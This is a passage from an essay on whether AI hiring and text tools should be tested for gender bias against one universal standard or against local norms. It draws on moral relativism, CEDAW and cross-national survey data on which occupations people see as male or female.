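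Many anthropologists had seen colonial powers justify conquest by calling other peoples backward, and the statement was partly a response to that. But even if science cannot rank cultures, it does not follow that everyone should respect them all. "Respect other cultures" is itself a moral standard, and the board wanted it to apply to everyone, including colonial powers whose own cultures rejected it. Critics also asked how anyone who accepted the statement could condemn Nazi Germany. In 1999 the association adopted a new declaration supporting human rights.

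The historical charge is stronger, because the United Nations had only 58 members in 1948, and most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. Prabhakaran and colleagues reply that the drafters included representatives of China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India, and that a larger group of countries shaped the two human-rights covenants of 1966, after widespread decolonisation. The Indian delegate, Hansa Mehta, usually gets the credit for changing "all men" to "all human beings" in the declaration's first article.

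Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that Western governments have sometimes used human rights for their own political ends, but add that people have also used them against colonial rule and authoritarian governments. The origin of an idea does not determine whether it is right. A woman refused a job in Lagos because of her sex has the same complaint whether a Lebanese, an Indian or a French delegate first expressed it.

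### Who speaks for a culture

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin supplied part of the moral argument that Donnelly's defence lacks. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, Okin (1998) observes that male elites accused of violating women's rights often reply, "But this is our culture." She thinks this reply hides disagreement within the culture. Much of any culture concerns home and family, so its rules weigh more heavily on women. The division of work at home also affects who has time to take part in public life, where people make and revise the rules. As a result, the people with the most say over what the culture requires are often those its rules burden least.

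Okin cites the 1995 UN women's conference in Beijing as evidence that the dissent exists. Its final programme requires states to protect all human rights whatever their cultural systems, and calls for an end to customs that violate women's rights. Okin reads this as the voice of thousands of activists from poorer countries who were tired of cultural excuses. In her 2001 talk *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, she asks anyone who claims rights for a group to make sure its women are consulted, not only its elders or men.

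Okin was writing about special legal rights for cultural groups, but her argument also applies to a local baseline for testing chatbots. Although a national survey does question women, its average gives no extra weight to the people a norm restricts. Suppose 70% of respondents consider a job improper for women. The other 30% may include nearly all the women who want to do it, and a model tuned to the majority would reproduce the view that they shouldn't.

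Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, objects that Okin's plan to consult younger women "smacks just a little of 'divide and rule'". He also points out that for many post-colonial peoples liberalism is not really a foreign value. This counts against any contrast between a liberal West and a patriarchal elsewhere, but it supports a common standard. Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism conflict but gives priority to tolerating cultural communities. A state that has oppressed a minority may also do further harm by forcing reform on it. This is a serious objection to some laws on marriage and religion, but it is harder to see what a community loses when a company's software ranks the community's women and men by the same criteria.

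Some women support the norms that limit them, so listening to women does not settle everything. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum discusses this problem in *Women and Human Development* (2000) as one of adaptive preferences, which are desires people have adjusted to the few options they have. One of her examples is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Men at the kiln could move up to better-paid work, but women never did. Jayamma did not protest, because she saw this as the way things were. A survey might have recorded her as content with the arrangement.

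Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction cannot be the test of justice, because the people who are worst off may have learned to expect little. Her test is what people are actually able to do and be, and her list of basic capabilities includes being able to seek work on equal terms with others. She does not require anyone to use the opportunity. A woman who could have become an engineer but chooses to stay at home still has the capability.

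This argument could let outsiders dismiss any preference they dislike as adapted. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh thought it patronising to treat women who reject feminism as indoctrinated. In *Susan Okin Responds*, her reply to critics, Okin argues that older women in particular may find it hard to question rules that have shaped their whole lives, and may owe their standing to having enforced them. She therefore insists on hearing from younger women, although she notes that they also disagree with one another, as in the French dispute over headscarves.

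Parekh's worry is a weaker objection to equal hiring than to a ban on a traditional practice. If a company considers women for every job, a woman who thinks driving is men's work can still choose not to apply. The standard only prevents employers from using her preference, adapted or not, as a reason to reject women who do want to drive.

### What reservations to CEDAW show

When a state ratifies a treaty, it can often enter a reservation that excludes or limits a provision for that state. In her 2001 talk, Okin said that CEDAW had attracted more reservations than any other human-rights treaty, and that most states gave cultural or religious reasons for them. Article 28(2) of CEDAW forbids reservations incompatible with the treaty's purpose, but states have entered sweeping ones anyway. These reservations weaken the claim that the whole world has agreed to a single standard.

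Okin argues that other governments apply a double standard when they respond to reservations, accepting cultural reasons for treating women unequally more readily than cultural reasons for racial discrimination or even for whaling. Anyone who thinks local custom can excuse a sexist hiring tool should also accept it as an excuse for a racist one, which few people would do. Reservations also raise her earlier question of who speaks for the culture, because governments make them.

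Many reservations to CEDAW concern only Article 29, on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice, and the treaty expressly lets states opt out of that. The cultural and religious objections that Okin describes centre on Article 16, on equality in marriage. When India ratified CEDAW in 1993, it declared that it would apply Article 16(1) and Article 5(a), on stereotyped roles, in keeping with its policy of not interfering in any community's personal affairs without that community's initiative and consent. It made no such declaration about Article 11, on employment. Some states have limited Article 11, but often on narrower points, such as Australia's reservation about paid maternity leave.

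States therefore agree much more firmly on equal access to jobs than on changing ideas about women's roles. This would not reassure Okin, who doubts that women can be equal at work if they are unequal in marriage. Still, a developer who wants to rely on what states have accepted has a stronger case with a hiring tool than with a story generator.

### Putting rights into local terms

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied how international ideas about human rights reach local communities. For *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006), she observed UN meetings and women's organisations in several countries, including India, China and Fiji. She found that these ideas usually spread through intermediaries, such as activists and lawyers, who understand both the international ideas and the local culture. They present a right through familiar stories and fit it to existing institutions, a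 process she calls vernacularisation. In India, for example, activists set up women's courts called *nari adalats*, which resemble traditional village councils but draw on ideas of women's rights when they handle family disputes.

Merry thinks this kind of translation changes the presentation more than the substance. People take up a right more readily if it fits what they already believe, but a right that fits those beliefs perfectly does not challenge them. A campaign in India might defend women auto-rickshaw drivers by praising mothers who support their families. If it stopped claiming that women without children may drive too, it would give up part of the right in order to make the rest popular.

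Merry also criticized UN officials. When the committee that monitors CEDAW questioned Fiji in 2002, members condemned *bulubulu*, a ceremony of apology that some families used to settle rape cases. Merry thought the committee had misjudged a custom with many other uses, and that the real problem was using it to keep rapists out of court. Her cases concern violence, so they are only indirect evidence about work, but they suggest that outsiders can apply a sound principle badly when they know little about the place.

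### From hiring decisions to stories

Human rights standards are clearest when applied to decisions. A tool that scores a woman lower than a man with an identical application breaks the rule of equal selection criteria, whatever the local association between gender and occupation. The definition of discrimination in Article 1 of CEDAW also covers unfairness that an invariance test would miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool rejects anyone who has taken a career break of more than two years, and that 30% of female applicants and 5% of male applicants have done so. The tool passes the test because changing an applicant's gender doesn't change the result. But it rejects women on this ground six times as often as men, and under the treaty such an effect can be discrimination even if nobody intended it.

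Career advice is nearly as clear a case. Article 10(a) requires states to give women and men the same conditions for vocational guidance, and the ILO convention covers guidance services under a national authority. If a state school's chatbot steers girls towards nursing and boys with the same marks towards engineering, it gives them unequal guidance even though it makes no final decision.

Human rights texts are much harder to apply to stories. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about mechanics and makes two of the mechanics women. No real woman has lost a job, so any harm has to come through readers, for example if girls conclude that the trade is closed to them. The texts do address harm of this sort. The provision on textbooks would apply fairly directly if a government used the model to write schoolbooks, and the UNESCO recommendation covers stereotyping in AI output generally. But neither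 defines a stereotype precisely enough to decide whether two women in 100 is too few.

Other rights are relevant to stories. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration protects freedom of expression, and Article 27 protects the right to take part in the cultural life of one's community. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) points out that cultural freedom has limits and must coexist with equality and non-discrimination. A novelist who asks for a story set in a garage with only male mechanics is using that freedom and denies nobody a job, so the novelist has a defence that an employer who wants an all-male garage does not.

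Some portrayals would still violate the rights standard. A model that refused to write about a female mechanic, or told a girl that women don't belong in the trade, would promote the kind of stereotyped role that CEDAW commits states to eliminating. But the four documents leave open a wide range between these cases and an equal split. For example, they give no basis for deciding whether a model that makes 40 of its 100 mechanics women is fairer than one that makes ten. A numerical target for portrayal would therefore have to be justified on other grounds.

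## The case for one principle applied to local facts

Many women in India borrow phones, as Sambasivan and colleagues heard in their interviews. A hiring tool that rejects applicants without their own phone number will probably turn away more women than men there, so a tester in India should check for this. In a country where nearly everyone owns a phone, the same check would find almost nothing. A tester could run the check in India and skip it in the other country while following the same principle in both places, that hiring tools should give women and men an equal chance of a job.

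Supporters of this third position agree that testers need local gender keys and local knowledge, but they deny that regional variation alone is a reason to change the principle.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman described the structure of such cases in *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978). Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France, but both may be following one principle, to drive on the side that law and custom designate. Harman was a relativist, but he didn't count this as relativism. He thought relativism requires that a moral demand apply to one person but not to another who also has some moral obligations, and that no deeper demand they share explain the difference by their circumstances. The phone check fails this last condition, because the demand for an equal chance explains why a tester needs the check in one country and not in the other.

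### From different answers to different standards

People can slide from regional variation to local standards without noticing how many steps they have taken. Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. Indian and American respondents give different answers about who usually works as a secretary.
2. So Indians and Americans have different moral beliefs about who should work as a secretary.
3. When societies have different moral beliefs, no single standard is correct for all of them.
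4. So each society's own beliefs determine what is fair there.
5. So a developer should hold an AI system in each country to that country's beliefs.

Few people would defend the argument in this form, and Kazemi and colleagues, who ran the survey, do not. It goes wrong at the second step, because they asked respondents only who usually does each job. An Indian who answers "men" and an American who answers "women" may not disagree, since each is presumably describing their own country and both may be right. The argument can get from these answers to a moral belief only by adding the premise that people think a job is proper for whichever gender usually does it. Some people probably do think so, but we can't tell from the survey how many.

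Even a plainly moral answer may depend on a belief about facts. Rachels, in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, imagines a poor society whose members refuse to eat cows because they believe that the souls of dead people inhabit them. Their values seem unusual, but they and their critics agree that it is wrong to eat a relative, and disagree only about whether a cow could be one.

Something similar could be true of work. Suppose two fathers both want their daughters to be safe, but one objects to women driving taxis at night because he thinks the streets are dangerous. If the fathers agreed about the danger, they might no longer disagree about the driving. Differences in conditions can have the same effect as differences in belief. But according to *Descriptive relativism* (Wong, 1998), relativists reply that such explanations don't cover every case, citing the moral status of the foetus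 as an example.

### Kinds of relativism

Suppose, then, that a survey does find a moral disagreement, and most people in one country say employers should prefer men. Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies differ in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives a stronger version, in which the disagreements are deep, widespread and much more significant than any agreements.

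Someone who goes on to say that preferring men is therefore fair in that country, though unfair elsewhere, is relying on metaethical relativism. And someone who says that foreigners must not criticise or obstruct the practice is relying on normative relativism, which Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines as the doctrine that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality. (Harman uses a similar name for something else, the claim that people can be subject to different ultimate demands.)

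A missionary could accept the descriptive claim completely, reject the other two, and conclude that most of the world is in error.

### The argument from disagreement

The best-known argument from descriptive to metaethical relativism starts with cases like one in Herodotus, in which the Greeks burned their dead fathers, the Callatians ate theirs, and each people was horrified by the other's custom. As Rachels summarizes it, the argument is that because different cultures have different moral codes, there is no objective truth in morality.

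Rachels says the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise is about what people believe and the conclusion is about what is true. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat, and nobody infers that its shape is a matter of opinion. He adds that the conclusion might still be true, but it would need a different argument.

Modern relativists mostly accept that disagreement alone is no reason to doubt that there is a single correct answer, and they offer a further argument. Wong agrees in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* and bases his case on what best explains certain disagreements. He thinks some of them arise because both sides care about things worth caring about but rank them differently, not because of missing evidence or bad reasoning.

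Wong gives an example from his childhood in a Chinese American family. His mother couldn't understand the American obsession with happiness, because she thought fulfilling one's responsibilities, above all to family, mattered most. Wong half agreed with her. He sees the same conflict across the world between moralities centred on relationships, including Confucian and Ubuntu ethics, and those centred on individual rights. He concludes that more than one morality is true or most justified, but not that every morality is.

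His opponents look for hidden mistakes, such as prejudice or self-interest. Men who say that men should have the jobs are easy to suspect of self-interest, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to show empirically that self-interest causes a disagreement, and that people can have selfish reasons for believing something true.

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams disputes the descriptive premise instead. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), she argues that relativists wrongly picture a culture as an integrated whole, isolated from others. Feleppa (2000) explains in *Book Review* that she draws on a familiar complaint that anthropologists generalised from a few informants, treated their views as authoritative and overlooked those of subordinate groups. Anthropologists who studied the same society have often produced conflicting accounts of it.

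Moody-Adams also thinks that people in any society can question its practices. This requires only that a practice disadvantages some group and that there is good reason to think the people who benefit would not choose to be in the disadvantaged group. A man who thinks driving is men's work can ask whether he would accept the rule if he were a woman who needed the wages.

Her point about informants is a strong objection to a study based on conversations with village elders, but a weaker one to a large random survey, at least if the women answer for themselves. She also argues that people can disagree morally only if they share many basic moral concepts. That seems right, but Wong only needs people to rank shared concepts differently, and two people who share the concepts of family duty and personal freedom may do so.

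Even if societies could never resolve their disagreement, that wouldn't show that each is right about itself. One could equally conclude that nobody knows what is right, or that moral judgements are neither true nor false. On either view, an Indian majority's beliefs would have no more authority over a hiring tool than its developer's.

### Evidence of a real difference in values

For supporters of local standards, surveys of what people think is right are better evidence than a survey about secretaries. International surveys have long included the question of whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, and the answers vary greatly between countries.

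In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of 34 countries, a median of 40% of respondents said that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, although a median of 94% said it was important for women to have the same rights as men. In a larger Pew survey of nearly 30,000 Indian adults, which ended in early 2020, about 80% agreed that men should come first when jobs are few. Even if every man agreed, about 60% of the women must have too, assuming women were half the sample.

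Some of these people may be thinking about families more than about gender. If they assume that a man supports a household and a woman adds to its income, they may want the scarce job to go where more people depend on it. Asking whether a widow with three children should have priority over a single man could separate the two views. Someone who says yes values supporting a family and is using gender as a rough guide to who does so, while someone who says no has a gender norm about paid work in general.

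A tool that gave priority to applicants with dependants could pass an invariance test for gender, but one that gave priority to men would fail.

But the first respondent may still disagree with many Americans about values, in particular whether a job is mainly an individual's opportunity or a household's livelihood. This disagreement is close to Wong's conflict between rights and relationships, and better information about who supports whom would not necessarily end it. Supporters of a single principle therefore have to concede that some differences between countries are not about facts.

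The disagreement may not fade with time. Pavelea and Matysiak (2026) find that attitudes to paid work by women and mothers have become more egalitarian, and that men and women differ little on this in most regions. But the gap between men and women on whether men should come first in the labour market has persisted. In some regions it has widened, partly because young men have become less egalitarian. Many people evidently accept that women work but still think men have the stronger claim to jobs.

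Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues, in *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, used two international surveys covering 78 countries and more than 86% of the world's population. As their title indicates, they think population change is holding back the growth of support for gender equality worldwide. This can happen even while opinion shifts towards equality in every country. For example, if two countries have 100 million people each, and support is 80% in one and 20% in the other, combined support is 50%. If support then rises by five percentage points in both, but the less egalitarian country doubles its population, combined support falls to 45%.

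### Walzer's thick and thin morality

The political philosopher Michael Walzer's theory of justice fits this kind of disagreement. He argues that the just way to distribute something depends on its "social meaning", or what people in a society understand it to be for. As Erin Kelly explains in *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics*, a practice can therefore be unjust in one society and not in another. On this view, favouring breadwinners for jobs is unjust where people understand jobs as careers open to talent, but may not be where they understand jobs as family livelihoods.

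Walzer accepts that some moral claims don't depend on local meanings. In *Thick and Thin* (1994) he recalls watching television coverage of the 1989 protests in Prague, where marchers carried signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what they meant and could have joined the march. They wanted an end to arbitrary arrests and to privileges for the party elite, and almost anyone from anywhere could support that. But he would not have expected to agree with them about how to run a health service.

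Walzer calls the shared part of morality thin and the detailed, local part thick. Thin morality includes objections to tyranny, brutality and the oppression of the poor, according to Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*. Walzer thinks it consists of features that recur in many thick moralities, rather than being a starting point that societies build on.

A tester who wants to apply Walzer's thin minimum everywhere and leave the rest to each country must decide whether equal hiring is part of that minimum. Preferring a male applicant when work is scarce is not obviously tyranny or brutality, so the minimum may not forbid it. Someone who wants to include equal access to jobs has to argue for it, perhaps on the ground that a woman who can't earn her own living may be unable to leave a violent husband.

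Prabhakaran and colleagues have a related hope for an "overlapping consensus" of values that people can endorse from within different moral traditions. The Pew figures suggest that people broadly agree that women should have the same rights as men, but that the same people disagree about who should get a job when jobs are scarce.

### What would follow if relativism were true

Even if metaethical relativism were true, a developer would still have to decide which groups' beliefs determine what is right, and there is no neutral way to do that. A woman who wants to drive a taxi in Delhi may belong to a religion, a caste, a trade union and a women's group, and these may disagree about whether she should.

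If the national majority decides what is fair, a woman who objects to its view is mistaken by definition. Women in Western countries once could not vote or own property, and Rachels points out that a relativist of this kind can say that the rules changed but not that they improved.

A relativist can reply that authority lies with a society's fundamental standards, which the majority may misunderstand. This reply makes room for dissent, but it also means that Pew's survey can't settle what those standards are. India's constitution forbids sex discrimination in government employment. If that ban expresses India's fundamental standards better than the view of the 80% does, a relativist should want a tool for shortlisting civil servants to treat women and men equally.

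In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer says that when a society's members disagree about the meaning of a good, justice requires institutions through which they can express and settle the dispute. A hiring tool tuned to the majority's view instead applies that view before the other side has been heard.

Harman's relativism makes moral standards depend on the individual, not the country. He thinks a moral demand applies to people only if they accept it, or fail to accept it because of ignorance, faulty reasoning or some mental defect. He suspects that some professional criminals in America are not subject to the moral demand against killing, because none of these failings explains why they reject it. On this view, an Indian employer who believes in equal hiring is bound by it, but an American employer who has thought it through and rejects it may not be.

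It also matters whose standards apply. Under appraiser relativism, the more common form, people judge by their own standards. An American developer who condemned an Indian company's preference for men would then be correct relative to American morality, a result that supporters of local standards do not want. Agent relativism uses the standards of the person being judged. But if a developer in California builds the tool and a manager in Delhi uses it, both have acted, and their standards may differ.

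Most philosophers think that relativism does not require tolerance, though many people are drawn to it because it seems to. If moral truths hold only relative to a society, then "people ought to be tolerant" is also true only relative to a society, and it may be false in an intolerant one.

Wong has tried to repair the connection between relativism and non-interference by adding a principle from Kant, who was not a relativist. Under this principle, nobody should interfere with other people unless they could justify the interference to them if those people were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, such justifications will often be unavailable. But much of the argument's force comes from the added principle, which binds only societies that accept it.

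People who believe in a single standard can also be tolerant. Rachels distinguishes judging a practice wrong from campaigning against it or using military force to stop it. A developer who thinks a preference for men is unfair can refuse to build it into a product without trying to reform any country.

### Choosing which facts count

The phrase "one principle, local facts" excludes less than it seems to. It fits even the principle that employers should treat women and men as local custom prescribes, since that principle applies everywhere and only the facts about custom vary. In practice, this principle would give supporters of local standards everything they ask for. Harman made a similar point about the view that an act is wrong if the person's society thinks so. He doubted that this view was clearly a form of relativism, because it looks like a moral principle meant for everybody.

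So a supporter of the third position has to say which local facts may change the result. Harman explains why the facts alone can't determine this. Any two situations are alike in some ways and different in others, and if a difference matters morally only when a moral principle makes it relevant, then choosing which facts count involves choosing a principle.

Suppose a delivery company uses an AI tool to rank applicants by how long they are likely to stay, with the same rule for everyone. Suppose also that in one city women drivers stay for an average of 10 months and men for 16, because customers harass the women and relatives press them to quit. The tool learns this and ranks men above women. The company can say that it has applied one principle, accurately, to local facts. A critic who accepts the same figures can say that an employer shouldn't count other people's hostility against an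 applicant, so the tool should ignore the gap.

The obvious repair is to restrict how local facts are used. A tester may use them to decide how to look for unequal treatment, such as which gender key to apply or whether to ask about phones. But other people's views about what women should do, and any pressure based on those views, may not reduce what an employer owes an applicant. With this restriction, the delivery company's tool is unfair under the third position, which leads to the same result as a human-rights standard in most hiring cases. The third position then needs the same moral defence as that standard, because the restriction is a claim about what people owe one another, which no survey could establish.

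## How much occupation-gender associations differ between countries

About 96% of the world's commercial drivers are men, according to International Labour Organisation data in the World Bank's *My mom hired a female driver! The economics of employment sex-segregation*, but women's share of teachers ranges from 22% in Tanzania to 87% in Latvia. A gender key that counts "teacher" as female-typed would fit Latvia but not Tanzania.

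### Who does the jobs

These figures are several years old and come from an article that presents Das, Kotikula and Carranza's working paper *Gender-Based Employment Segregation* (2019) and compares occupations across 80 countries. "Teacher" is also a broad label. If women hold most nursery posts and men most university posts in two countries, the country with proportionally more nursery teachers will have the higher female share overall. This could explain part of the gap between Tanzania and Latvia.

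The ILO has since counted occupations at a finer level, but for the world as a whole. People Matters reports that a March 2026 ILO brief classed 82 of 436 occupations as female-dominated, 89 as male-dominated and 266 as mixed, though these counts add up to 437. According to eTrade for all, women are concentrated in office jobs such as secretary, receptionist and payroll clerk, and men in construction, manufacturing and manual trades.

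The mixed group could include both jobs that women and men share evenly in every country and jobs that are mostly female in some countries and mostly male in others. If women hold 80% of the posts in one country and 20% in another with the same number of posts, the combined figure is 50%. A worldwide count therefore can't show how many jobs are of the second kind.

More recent regional figures exist for whole industries. IFC's *Where are Women?* (2026), from the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, uses ILO data, two-thirds of it from 2022 or later. Depending on the region, women make up 45% to 75% of healthcare workers, 28% to 45% of workers in agribusiness and 26% to 45% in the manufacturing industries it covers. But healthcare includes doctors, nurses, clerks and logistics staff, so its female share can differ between regions even if the share in each job is the same.

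Some national figures contradict familiar associations. Worldwide, most information technology workers are men, but women hold more than half the jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in Mongolia, Belarus and Lesotho, according to ILO figures in NewsClick's *ILO Report Highlights Global Occupational Gender Disparities, Senior Management Gender Gap*.

Female shares differ between countries, sometimes enough to reverse an occupation's gender association. These statistics are too coarse to show how often that happens. Psychologists have collected more detailed data on what people believe about jobs, using the same list of jobs in several countries.

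### Rank order

Misersky, Gygax and colleagues (2013) collected the largest set of estimates in *Norms on the gender perception of role nouns*. They asked 1,408 students, who answered in Czech, English, French, German, Italian, Norwegian or Slovak, what percentage of the people in various roles were women. The list had 422 role nouns, which are words for what a person does or is, such as "butchers" or "cashiers". Each student rated a random half of the list in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers told students to estimate the actual proportions, not the ones they would like to see.

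The researchers averaged the answers for each noun and compared the languages two at a time. The rank correlations ranged from 0.86, between English and Slovak, to 0.96, between Czech and Slovak. In *Norms on the Gender Perception of Role Nouns*, Gabriel, Kim and colleagues (2023) then gave the same list to 80 students in China, 77 in Finland and 134 in Russia. The correlations were 0.84 between Finnish and Russian, 0.83 between Chinese and Finnish, and 0.80 between Chinese and Russian.

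Two lists of averages will differ somewhat even when they come from the same population. Gabriel and colleagues' design gives a rough estimate of this noise, because half the students in each country saw a scale with women on the left and half saw one with women on the right. The two halves' averages correlated at 0.95 to 0.98, so noise explains little of the gap between 0.80 and a perfect 1.0. Most of the gap must come from differences between the countries, the groups of students or the translations.

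Even with a rank correlation of 0.80, about one noun in five would fall in the more female half of one country's list and the more male half of the other's, if the ratings in both countries followed a bell curve. At 0.96, it would be about one in twelve.

Burnel, Esnard and colleagues (2026), in *Data From the NeFeLaE Project*, found similar agreement when they asked about each job's image rather than its perceived share of men and women. In mid-2024, 116 people in France and 110 in Brazil used a slider to rate whether each of 56 jobs was "perceived as rather masculine or rather feminine". The researchers scored the answers from 0 (masculine) to 100 (feminine). The rank correlation between the two countries was 0.88.

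The choice of jobs partly explains these high figures. Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015) write in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms* that the 422 role nouns were meant to be ones that people stereotypically apply to women or to men. Burnel and colleagues then took most of their 56 jobs from that list and kept to ones with a known stereotype. People in almost any country will rate lumberjacks as mostly male and childminders as mostly female, so ratings for a list full of such jobs will correlate highly between countries even if the countries disagree about the rest.

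In the averages that Burnel and colleagues published, French raters placed 21 of the 56 jobs between 40 and 60, where stereotypes are weak. Among those 21, the rank correlation with Brazil is only 0.55. Two jobs, pastry chef and rider, cause most of the drop, and without them the correlation is 0.85. The two countries therefore agree fairly well even about the less stereotyped jobs, apart from a few on which they disagree strongly.

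Another limitation of the role nouns is that Misersky and colleagues chose words likely to have equivalents in most of their languages, which leaves out jobs found mainly in one region, such as auto-rickshaw driver. The list also includes words that aren't jobs, such as "bingo players", "cat owners" and "babies", so its correlations describe roles in general and not only occupations.

The raters may also have been unusually alike. All of Gabriel and colleagues' Chinese participants studied psychology at one university, and 69 of the 77 Finns were women. The shortage of men may not matter much, because women and men gave similar answers on average in all seven European samples. But students in Shandong and Turku may have more in common with each other than with farmers in their own countries.

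For *Gender at Work across Nations*, Froehlich, Olsson and colleagues surveyed 1,918 adults in September 2018 in Chile, China, Colombia, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Spain, Sweden and the United States. They recruited each national sample to match the population's mix of ages and genders, but only from an online survey panel, so people without internet access were missing. The survey asked what percentage of workers in each of twelve jobs were men. In every country, respondents thought on average that there were more men in the seven jobs that earlier American research had found to be male-dominated than in the five it had found to be female-dominated. This is strong evidence that belief in a broad division between, say, soldiers and nurses is not limited to students. The survey can't show much more, because it covered only twelve jobs, all chosen for their American stereotypes.

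Translation, by contrast, makes countries look more different than they are. In Gabriel and colleagues' list, the Finnish word for "caretakers" means janitors (literally "house men"), while the Russian word means people who look after the sick. If Finns and Russians gave different answers, they were answering about different jobs. Misersky and colleagues warn of the same problem with "vice chancellor", who runs a university in Britain, and the German *Vizekanzler*, who is the deputy head of government.

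The evidence that countries rank jobs in a similar order is good for Europe, and fairly good for China, Russia and Brazil. It is thin for South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, which none of these four studies covered.

### Strength

Froehlich and colleagues' results are the best evidence on strength, because they published an average for each job in each country. They asked for the percentage of men, so the perceived shares of women below are what remains:

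| Job | Lowest perceived share of women | Highest perceived share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 18% (Colombia) | 37% (Japan) |
| Rescue service worker | 24% (Russia) | 43% (Chile) |
| Judge | 31% (United States) | 45% (Russia) |
| Therapist | 46% (United States) | 61% (Japan) |
| Nurse | 54% (Indonesia) | 73% (Russia) |
| Carer for the elderly | 53% (Mexico) | 78% (Russia) |
| Nursery teacher | 55% (Japan) | 78% (Russia) |
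| Secretary | 59% (Spain) | 76% (Russia) |

Indonesians thought that women were a small majority of nurses, while Russians thought they were nearly three-quarters. The wording of the questions may explain some of the Russian figures, since the ordinary Russian word for a nurse means "medical sister". Wording is less likely to explain why Russians also gave the highest figure for judges.

Froehlich and colleagues found no sign that people in less equal countries see a wider gap between men's jobs and women's jobs. The perceived gap averaged about 29 percentage points and did not depend on a country's score on a United Nations index of gender inequality.

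Garnham and colleagues checked how well these beliefs match reality by comparing the British students' answers from the study by Misersky and colleagues with the true figures, taken mostly from official statistics. They found figures for 290 of the 422 role nouns, and the correlation with the students' answers was 0.76. For 85 of these nouns, the official category was a poor match. "Manager", for instance, appeared in 1,336 job descriptions. The correlation was 0.27 for those 85 nouns and 0.85 for the other 205.

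The students were good at judging which jobs had more women, but their average answers ran only from 15% to 84% women, while the official figures ran from 0% to 100%. Garnham and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to choose 0% or 100% when they know there are exceptions, or may want to look open-minded. Averaging also narrows the range, because a few answers in the wrong direction pull an extreme average towards the middle.

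Some of the official extremes are also artifacts of missing data. When a survey found too few women in a job for a reliable estimate, the statisticians published no number, and Garnham and colleagues counted it as zero. This makes little difference for electricians, since there were 470,749 men and probably no more than about 4,700 women, or 1% of the total. But there were only 6,305 male shoemakers, so women could have been anywhere from 0% to 43% of the trade.

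Official categories can also make accurate estimates look wrong. The students' estimate of the male share of barbers was more than 50 percentage points above the official figure, which Garnham and colleagues list among the notable errors. But Britain's official classification groups barbers with hairdressers, most of whom are women, so the students may have been right about barbers.

Froehlich and colleagues made the same kind of comparison across their ten countries, though official figures were often missing for China, Russia, Colombia and Indonesia. The correlation was again high, at 0.84, and people in every country underestimated how unevenly women and men were spread across the jobs. The correlation pools all the jobs and countries, so it could be high only because people everywhere know that most soldiers are men and most nurses are women. It doesn't show that people know how the share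 of women in a given job differs between their own country and others.

If people everywhere pull their answers towards 50%, the true differences in strength may be larger than those in the table. But some of the differences may come from careless answers. Japanese respondents estimated, on average, that 63% of Japanese soldiers were men, with a standard deviation of 34.5 points. A spread that wide is possible only if some of them answered that more than two-thirds were women, probably because they misread the question as asking for the percentage of women. If more people made this mistake in Japan than in Colombia, Japan's average would be lower than Colombia's even if people in both countries believed the same thing.

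The strength of an association is therefore the hardest of the three properties to compare. It does seem to vary a lot, since the table has gaps of 14 to 25 points and the official figures for teachers differ by 65 points. But a developer shouldn't conclude much from a difference of five or ten points between two national surveys.

### Direction

What matters most for a gender key is direction, meaning whether people think most workers in a job are men or women. Direction was the same in all ten countries for eleven of Froehlich and colleagues' twelve jobs, the exception being therapist. Respondents in Colombia, Japan, Russia and Sweden thought that most therapists were women, and those in the other six countries thought that most were men, although the average was within a point or two of 50% in several of the six. The United States was one of the six, even though the researchers had classed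 the job as female-dominated based on American research, so the mismatch there can't be explained by applying an American label to other countries.

Burnel and colleagues looked at direction job by job. They called a job feminine or masculine in a country if its average rating differed from 50 by more than chance would explain, and neutral otherwise. By this test, 13 jobs were feminine in both France and Brazil, and 34 were masculine in both. These 47 include some very weak associations, such as voice actor, which scored 49 in France and 47 in Brazil and counts as masculine in both. The other nine jobs fell into different categories:

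| Job | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 35 | 64 |
| Pastry chef | 41 | 72 |
| Rider | 48 | 15 |
| Educator | 49 | 59 |
| Specialist educator | 49 | 56 |
| Translator | 56 | 49 |
| Singer | 52 | 48 |
| Comedian | 47 | 50 |
| Writer | 46 | 49 |

Only cook and pastry chef clearly reverse their gender association between the two countries. The rest are neutral in one of them, and most of the differences between the countries are small.

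Rider has the widest gap, at 33 points, which may be a result of translation. The natural French word, *cavalier*, suggests someone on a horse, while the Portuguese *cavaleiro* can also mean a knight. Burnel and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

The difference in ratings for the two kitchen jobs is harder to dismiss. The survey gave every job in its masculine grammatical form, which, as Misersky and colleagues warn, can make people think of men, yet Brazilian raters still rated cook and pastry chef as feminine. The two groups may have had different workplaces in mind, with the French thinking of restaurants and the Brazilians of school canteens or private homes. In that case the countries would differ about what a typical cook is, but a system that used the French association in Brazil would still be using the wrong one. The difference could also come from the raters' ages, since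 the Brazilians, whom the researchers recruited from academia, were 26 on average and the French were 39.

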